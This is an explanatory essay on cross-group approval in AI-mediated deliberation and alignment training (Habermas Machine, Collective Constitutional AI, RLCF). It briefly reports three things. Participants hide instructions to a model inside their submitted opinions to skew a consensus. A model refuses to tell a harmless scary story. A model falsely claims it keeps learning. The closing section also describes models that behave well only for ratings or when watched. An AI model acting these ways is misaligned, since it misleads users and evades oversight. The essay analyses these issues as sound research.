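Participants also ranked the statements, because people can agree with a demand without caring much about it. A statement earned 1 point from each person who ranked it first, 1/2 for second place, 1/3 for third, and so on. The researchers averaged the points within each side and then across the three sides, so a larger side had no extra influence. The ceasefire demand scored 0.88, and no other demand to world leaders scored above 0.33. Since second place earns only half a point, an average of at least 76% of people across the three sides must have ranked the ceasefire first.

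The final vote solves a problem with AI summaries of Polis conversations, which may combine statements into a sentence that participants never voted on. The language model also replaced negotiations over wording, which can take months, with a step that took a few hours. But the participants were all peacebuilders who had chosen to take part, so the 84–96% is weak evidence about Israelis and Palestinians in general. There was also no comparison group, so nobody knows whether participants would have found the same common ground in ordinary meetings.

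Konya and colleagues warn that bridging scores may favor vague statements, because people agree on them more easily than on concrete ones. Dong and colleagues found that ambiguous statements had no advantage on Polis. The ceasefire demand was specific enough to act on, but it does not settle borders, security arrangements or the status of refugees, which a peace agreement would need to do.

### From agreeing to reasoning better

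These systems help people find statements they can agree on, but neither study measured whether people knew more or made better judgments afterward. The group agreement index can't show this. If three of five members believe a claim and persuade the other two, the index rises from 20 to 100 whether the claim is true or false.

The Habermas Machine's designers acknowledge that it can't check facts, so ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. The representative group in the British experiment heard no experts, unlike a normal citizens' assembly. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which proposes a way to assess democratic AI systems, says in a sample report that the machine looks for common ground among people who are assumed to be informed already. The follow-up essay says that the original design "deliberately bracketed" the quality of information. The machine's designers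 reply that it should be one part of a larger process, with balanced participants and other sources of expertise.

That answer works well for a citizens' assembly that already has experts and briefing papers. It works less well for the cheap, large-scale consultations that make AI mediation attractive, because organizers would be tempted to skip the expensive parts.

Other critics object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes an argument by Volpe that a machine designed to maximize consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the training goal, data and voting rule all build in a view of what deliberation is for. The choice between drafts X and Y above is a small example. Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement can record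 a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account without sharing every view in it. This is true of individual statements, but the machine is still trained on endorsement, so its training doesn't reward keeping a useful disagreement that makes a statement less popular.

*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. The Habermas Machine removes much of that side by keeping participants apart, although this also frees them from social pressure. In the Israeli-Palestinian project, the clearest example of people reasoning together came from a conversation rather than a score. The Israeli group had named "justification" of the October 7 attack as a red line, and others feared this would rule out discussing the attack's causes. A small group of facilitators and stakeholders from both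 sides worked out that calling the attack morally right crossed the line, but explaining what had led to it did not. This distinction then helped people discuss other painful subjects.

People can also change their minds without moving closer to their opponents. In the experiment behind *DeliberationBench* (2026), people talked with a language model about political questions, and 44% said the conversation had changed their views, but the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican did not shrink. It had shrunk in the original deliberative polls on the same questions, in which people studied balanced materials and discussed them in groups. This suggests that the materials and the other people matter. The experiment used one-to-one chats rather than mediation, so the result isn't direct evidence against the Habermas Machine.

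AI can also affect who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation that used AI, especially if they were already skeptical of the technology. The AI could then find agreement partly because the people most likely to object had stayed away. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) found that participants can also skew a consensus statement by hiding instructions to the model in the opinions they submit, though defenses reduce the problem.

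*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and has AI representatives deliberate for people, who have limited time to read, write and return to a discussion. This could make much larger deliberations possible. But if a person's AI does the reading and answers the objections, the result is even weaker evidence that the person has learned anything.

A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether the Habermas Machine improves reasoning. Researchers could randomly assign groups to use the machine with balanced briefing papers, use it without them, or read the papers alone. Before and after, everyone would take a factual quiz and forecast a few measurable outcomes, such as next year's number of asylum applications. If the machine improves reasoning, the groups that use it should become more accurate as well as more united.

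### Which proposals check the evidence?

| Proposal | Whose approval counts? | What tests the facts? |
|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Group members, first predicted and then real | Nothing built in |
| Israeli-Palestinian dialogue | All three sides in a final vote | Nothing built in; reviewers checked wording and fairness |
| Community notes for everything | Readers, at first as predicted by AI | Sources in the notes, if readers use them |
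| Reliability tracking | Nobody's | Primary sources and later events |
| Provenance tracing | Nobody's | The chain of sources behind a claim |
| Prediction markets | Nobody's | Whether the event happens |

Forethought also sketches reliability tracking and provenance tracing. Reliability tracking would collect a public figure's past statements and have AI compare factual claims with primary sources, predictions with what happened, and promises with what the person did. Readers would see a separate rating for each type of claim. A politician could no longer rely on voters forgetting a failed prediction, even one that both parties had found convincing.

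Provenance tracing would follow a claim back through its citations to the original data. If both sides relied on the same mistaken report, the chain of sources would show that their agreement depends on one document. The tool would also look for circular citations, where articles cite each other and nobody has the data. It would be harder to build than the tools in the other sketches, and Forethought warns that errors could accumulate as AI checks each link in a long chain.

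Prediction markets are another way to test beliefs, because they reward people who turn out to be right. In *d/acc*, Buterin imagines a disease outbreak in 2042. A market puts the chance of at least 10,000 local cases at 60%, so people know to take this outbreak more seriously than the usual false alarms. But markets need a question that will have a clear answer by a set date. They can estimate how many people a new asylum policy would admit, but not how many a country ought to admit. Bridging is more useful for the second question, which has no outcome to check.

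The evidence checks also bring back the problem bridging was meant to solve, because somebody has to decide which sources to trust. Forethought suggests letting users choose their own on controversial subjects, or marking those subjects as controversial. If the left and the right choose different sources, the tool will reproduce the divide by giving each side reliability ratings that suit it.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised a related worry, that people may not trust AI models to be free of subtle bias. The reply agreed that trust matters and pointed to another of the sketches, tests of how honestly AI models reason. In a "flip test," for example, testers give a model the same scenario twice but swap the party or company that holds each position. If the verdict changes with the name, the model is biased. No one needs to know the right answer to run this kind of test, so people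 who disagree about politics could still accept its result.

The follow-up essay on the Habermas Machine suggests letting participants challenge one another's factual claims in a side discussion modeled on Community Notes. AI would help by finding sources, and the whole group would see the corrections that won broad support. This would bring evidence into the deliberation, but a correction that one side refused to accept would stay hidden, as on X. Organizers could avoid that by showing everyone the original source as soon as someone challenges a claim, and using the vote only to choose which explanation appears with the source.

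## Can cross-group approval be used to train AI models?

Most of the tools described so far use cross-group approval to select which finished text people see. Developers can also use it to shape the model that writes the text. They can let the public choose the model's rules, or they can train the model to maximize approval across groups.

### How ordinary training favors the majority

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. The developers then adjust the chatbot to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024) points out that this method assumes everyone's choices reflect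 a single true score for each answer, plus some noise.

Suppose that 80 of 100 raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2 and the other 20 prefer answer 2. The standard formula is:

chance of preferring answer 1 = e^(score 1) / (e^(score 1) + e^(score 2))

To match the 80%, the reward model must score answer 1 about 1.39 points higher. If the chatbot was equally likely to write either answer before training, its odds of writing answer 1 become 4^(1/β) to 1, where β is the strength of the penalty. It writes answer 1 in 80% of cases when β = 1, in 94% when β = 0.5, and practically always when β = 0.1, which leaves the 20 raters with almost no influence. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls this narrowing "preference collapse."

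The reward model can also misjudge the minority. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 70% of the second group's choices. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, this fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

### A constitution written on Polis

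Anthropic's Constitutional AI method replaces many of the human comparisons with written principles. A model compares two answers using a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful," and its choices supply the training signal. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked the public for the principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues write that they believe the resulting language model was the first fine-tuned on principles collected from the public.

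They recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population on age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. The participants used a version of Polis that made them vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After moderators removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, unclear or irrelevant, 275 remained.

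Polis found two opinion groups, and the researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus. They worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, to make the two comparable. This set the minimum score at 0.723, which means about 85% agreement in each group if both groups supported a statement equally. The median statement scored 0.70, so the cut-off excluded many statements that both groups liked nearly as much. The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as 75 instructions.

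The selection step was stricter than majority rule, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The larger group had nearly twice as many members as the smaller one. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller group had supported a statement, about 83% of all participants would have agreed with it, but its score would have been only 0.57. Two opposing statements failed for lack of agreement across the groups. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. Leaving both out avoided taking sides but gave the model no guidance on that conflict. Huang and colleagues did not compare their list with one chosen by a plain vote, so it isn't clear how much bridging changed the constitution.

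They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions:

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, from human comparisons (Elo points) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine dimensions |

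In the harm comparisons, the public model scored 0 and the other model scored 22. The gap is barely significant and corresponds to the higher-scoring model winning about 53% of comparisons. The paper labels this score "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in the table, so it is unclear which model did better. The clearest benefit is the reduction in bias, especially bias related to disability, which the public constitution mentions.

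The researchers also wrote prompts to reveal differences between the models. When they asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was real, while the other model said it had no view. But the public model refused to tell a scary story, apparently because one principle favored the response that was "least scary." Asked whether it could learn new things, it answered "Absolutely!" and said that more data made it smarter. The other model said, more accurately, that its knowledge was fixed by its initial training. The public constitution favored the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement." People probably wanted AI to improve, but the reworded principle rewarded a model for saying it improved.

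### More specific rules for chatbots

Broad principles leave many questions open, such as what a chatbot should tell someone who asks about vaccines. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), Konya, Schirch, Aviv Ovadya and colleagues tested a way to draft more specific policies on medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts.

For each policy, 250–300 Americans first learned about the issue and discussed it on Remesh. Software ranked their responses by approval in the demographic group that liked each one least, and GPT-4 turned the top responses into draft clauses. Experts revised the draft, another 250–300 people commented on it, and about 1,000 people voted on the final version. Each run took about two weeks and cost roughly $10,000.

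The medical policy had 75% support overall and at least 70% in every demographic group. The corresponding figures were 78% and 72% for the vaccine policy, and 81% and 75% for the policy on wars. These results are good evidence of agreement because people voted on the actual wording. The vaccine policy included a concrete rule that chatbots should trust medical journals over pharmaceutical companies when the two conflict.

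People can still approve of incompatible ideas. In one vaccine discussion, the software estimated that 55% of participants agreed that the AI should rely heavily on sources such as the CDC and WHO, and that 55% agreed that it should avoid the topic altogether. If both estimates are right, at least 10% agreed with both statements. Support was also weaker for some of the clauses that would guide a chatbot most. In the medical policy, 80% supported giving general advice on healthy living, but only 64% supported a ranking of medical evidence that put professional guidelines first and doctors' opinions last.

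The researchers did not train a model on these policies. They acknowledge that facilitators made many important decisions and that the process doesn't directly handle questions that someone has to decide even though people disagree.

### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

Li and colleagues propose using bridging more directly, in the reward itself. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF) and describe how it could train a model to write Community Notes:

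1. A reward model predicts how different types of users would rate a draft note.
2. Software uses the predicted ratings to calculate the note intercept that the draft would be expected to get.
3. That intercept becomes the reward, so the model learns to write notes that people with differing viewpoints would find helpful.

The Supernotes experiment used a similar calculation to choose among finished drafts, but under RLCF the model itself changes.

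Li and colleagues did not train a model this way. X has since trained a version of Grok on Community Notes data, but Miller and colleagues do not isolate the effect of that training. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the name RLCF for training on citations. Citations show what a scientific community values, but they do not require opposed groups to agree. RLCF based on cross-group approval therefore seems to lack a controlled test.

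A hypothetical example shows how the reward could change a model's behavior. A city has 80 users in group A and 20 in group B, and someone asks whether it should ban cars from its center. Answer 1 argues for a ban, while Answer 2 gives the best reasons on both sides.

| | Approval in A (of 80) | Approval in B (of 20) | Average over all users | Lowest group approval | Height at zero (RLCF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
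| Answer 1 | 0.95 | 0.15 | **0.79** | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Answer 2 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 | **0.60** | **0.63** |

The last column uses the earlier straight-line version of Community Notes, with the groups at −0.5 and +0.5. Rewarding the average would teach the model to argue for the ban, while the other two rewards would teach it to present both sides.

RLCF and the lowest group rate don't always favor the same answer. If B's approval of Answer 1 rose to 0.35, the answer's intercept would be 0.65 and RLCF would favor it, even though most of B still disliked it. X's limit on the note factor would rule this out, but Li and colleagues mention only the intercept as the reward.

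### Rewarding the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues tested a reward closer to the "lowest group approval" column, based on the egalitarian principle that society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. Their method first sorts raters into a chosen number of groups by repeatedly assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices and retraining each model on its own group. While training the chatbot, it finds the group with the lowest average reward at each step and adjusts the chatbot to raise that group's reward.

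In one test against the original chatbot, the chatbot trained by the researchers' method won 60% of comparisons judged by the smaller group's preferences, while one trained by ordinary RLHF, with ten times as many users in the larger group, won 45%. Judged by the larger group's preferences, they won 57.5% and 55.1%, respectively, so protecting the minority did not seem to hurt the majority. But GPT-4 both simulated the users and judged the results, and the test used only 50 prompts, so it is more a demonstration than strong evidence about real groups.

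*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) proves a simple case of the problem, in which a change takes one unit of reward from a minority with share ε and gives one unit to everyone else. The average reward rises by 1 − 2ε, or 0.8 for a 10% minority, so the change scores higher under an average reward. If the minority was already the worst off, the change scores lower under a reward based on the worst-off users.

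The worst-off reward has two weaknesses that RLCF partly avoids. Chakraborty and colleagues average each group's reward over all prompts, so a chatbot could please a group with recipes and travel tips while always taking the other side on politics. RLCF scores each text separately. The worst-off reward also requires comparing groups' satisfaction, but a group's choices between pairs of answers show only the difference between the answers' scores. Adding ten points to every score in one group would leave its predicted choices unchanged but could change which group counts as worst off. Community Notes ratings use a common scale, although people may still interpret "helpful" differently.

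### The wider case for community feedback

Audrey Tang has become the best-known advocate of RLCF. In *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025), Tang argues that a small group of researchers and executives cannot decide what alignment means for everyone. Tang proposes that companies publish the rules their models follow, make it easier for users to switch services, and use RLCF to tune AI assistants to the needs of particular communities. In an interview, Tang said that anyone could already hold a local assembly and tune a model on its conclusions.

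The economist Glen Weyl, who wrote the book *Plurality* with Tang, shares much of this outlook. They have also proposed that social platforms reward content that bridges communities. They see differences between people as a resource for cooperation, so they treat bridging as a general aim for technology as well as a way to choose notes.

Tang's description of RLCF goes further than the method Li and colleagues propose. Tang says the AI gets its reward "when previously polarized camps understand each other more," but the reward in Li and colleagues' method is only the predicted approval of a text. Rewarding mutual understanding would require measuring it, for example by testing whether people can describe their opponents' views accurately.

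Tang's main evidence comes from Taiwan, where 447 randomly invited citizens discussed how to stop online scams. Parliament then passed new laws unanimously, and Tang writes that the scam advertisements were gone by 2025. This supports involving citizens in making rules for technology, but it doesn't test RLCF, since no model was trained on the citizens' approval.

### Would the answers be bland or flattering?

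Li and colleagues worry that RLCF could produce bland notes, so they suggest also rewarding notes that have a new style or follow a different line of research. This should increase variety, but a model could still avoid a question in many original ways.

The public constitution offers mixed evidence on this. The model trained on it declined to give political opinions more often than the model trained on Anthropic's constitution. This probably explains why its answers matched every American political group's opinions 2–3 percentage points less well. But it was more direct on some questions, such as whether companies should be allowed to dump toxic waste in rivers. People approved the constitution's rules, not the model's answers, so these results are only weak evidence of what RLCF would do.

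Training a model on approval can also teach it to please people. Tang blames ChatGPT's flattery on training based on which answers individuals prefer. A bridging reward might reduce flattery, because flattering one side's opinions usually annoys the other. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) gives some reason to think that partisan training affects flattery. Its models were trained on either Democrats' or Republicans' survey answers, then shown posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly in a personal dispute. On some posts, the two kinds of models differed in how strongly they validated the writer.

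A bridging reward could discourage that kind of partisan validation, but it would not discourage flattery that both sides enjoy or a confident tone that makes a weak answer sound reliable. Li and colleagues suggest having one AI attack a note while another defends it, so that raters notice errors they would otherwise miss. That would address the problem more directly than recruiting more raters who are open to the same flattery.

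*Position* (2026) objects to treating people's preferences as the main target. It argues for a "non-negotiable objective floor" that takes priority over them, even though this would rule out many things people want. Such a floor could prevent a model from following a prejudice that both sides share. But somebody would have to choose the floor, and one way is a public process like the one on Polis.

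### Should approval decide factual answers?

Approval is a poor reward for factual answers. Suppose someone asks about the false rumor on the Los Angeles vote count. Answer 1 says the rumor is false, and Answer 2 says reports differ. If these answers get the same approval as those in the car example, RLCF and the worst-off reward would both train the model to give the evasive answer.

Good content can fail to win cross-group approval, and this problem is more serious in training than in Community Notes. A good note that fails to win agreement stays hidden, but people can still write another one like it, whereas a model trained on cross-group approval may stop giving that kind of answer altogether.

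The best reply is to ask people to approve rules for handling evidence instead of answers. People who disagree about a vaccine may still agree that medical journals are more reliable than a manufacturer's claims. Konya and colleagues drafted a policy that had at least 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Huang and colleagues found that a publicly chosen constitution with many principles about facts produced a clear answer on the moon landing. For questions with checkable answers, such as many in math and coding, developers can reward correctness directly.

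Rules about evidence will not settle everything. People may accept a rule in general but reject it when they dislike the result, and someone still has to check whether the model applied it correctly.

### Whose approval counts?

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a model trained on the combined choices of unrepresentative contractors will not reflect society's preferences. Bridging still requires someone to choose which people to consult, though it makes that choice more visible. The public constitution represents Americans who had heard of generative AI, but a model trained on it could serve people anywhere. Konya and colleagues also have to name a "target public" before their process begins.

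Tang proposes many local models instead of one for the whole world. This suits a town or an association that wants help with its own affairs. It works less well when a community's choices affect outsiders, or when most of its members agree to mistreat a minority. A reward based on the worst-off group could protect that minority, but only if the software identifies it as a group. Chakraborty and colleagues used two groups in their experiments, so a third group with different needs could have been counted as part of one of them.

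*Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that training on social feedback should not punish nonconformity or treat a belief as true because many people hold it. RLCF could do both if developers used it for every task. Someone who asks for help defending an unusual religious view should get a good defense, even if most people would dislike it.

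Li and colleagues suggest a narrower role for RLCF. They expect personal AI assistants to adapt information to each user, and they see Community Notes as a shared source that does the opposite. RLCF makes much more sense for notes that everyone will see than for a private conversation.

### What part of alignment could this solve?

Cross-group approval could help decide what an AI system should do, but it does not ensure that the system does it. The public constitution favors responses that are "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans." Wide agreement on that principle does not show that a model trained on it would never seek control. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether their model followed its constitution, and they let the model weigh conflicting principles. According to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow a specific principle.

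Tang is more optimistic, listing the concentration of power and loss of control among the risks that can be "easily rectified" by relying on relationships within communities. The evidence doesn't support this. A model that behaves well only to earn high ratings would get the same reward as one that behaves well for better reasons, even if the raters disagree about everything else. Competition could also favor AI systems that act without waiting for a community's approval.

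Tang's proposals for government purchasing standards and easier switching could reduce that competitive pressure, and published rules would help outsiders notice when a model breaks them. This oversight is useful, but it does not depend on RLCF. Developers would still need to test how a model behaves when it has real power to act and does not expect anyone to rate the result.
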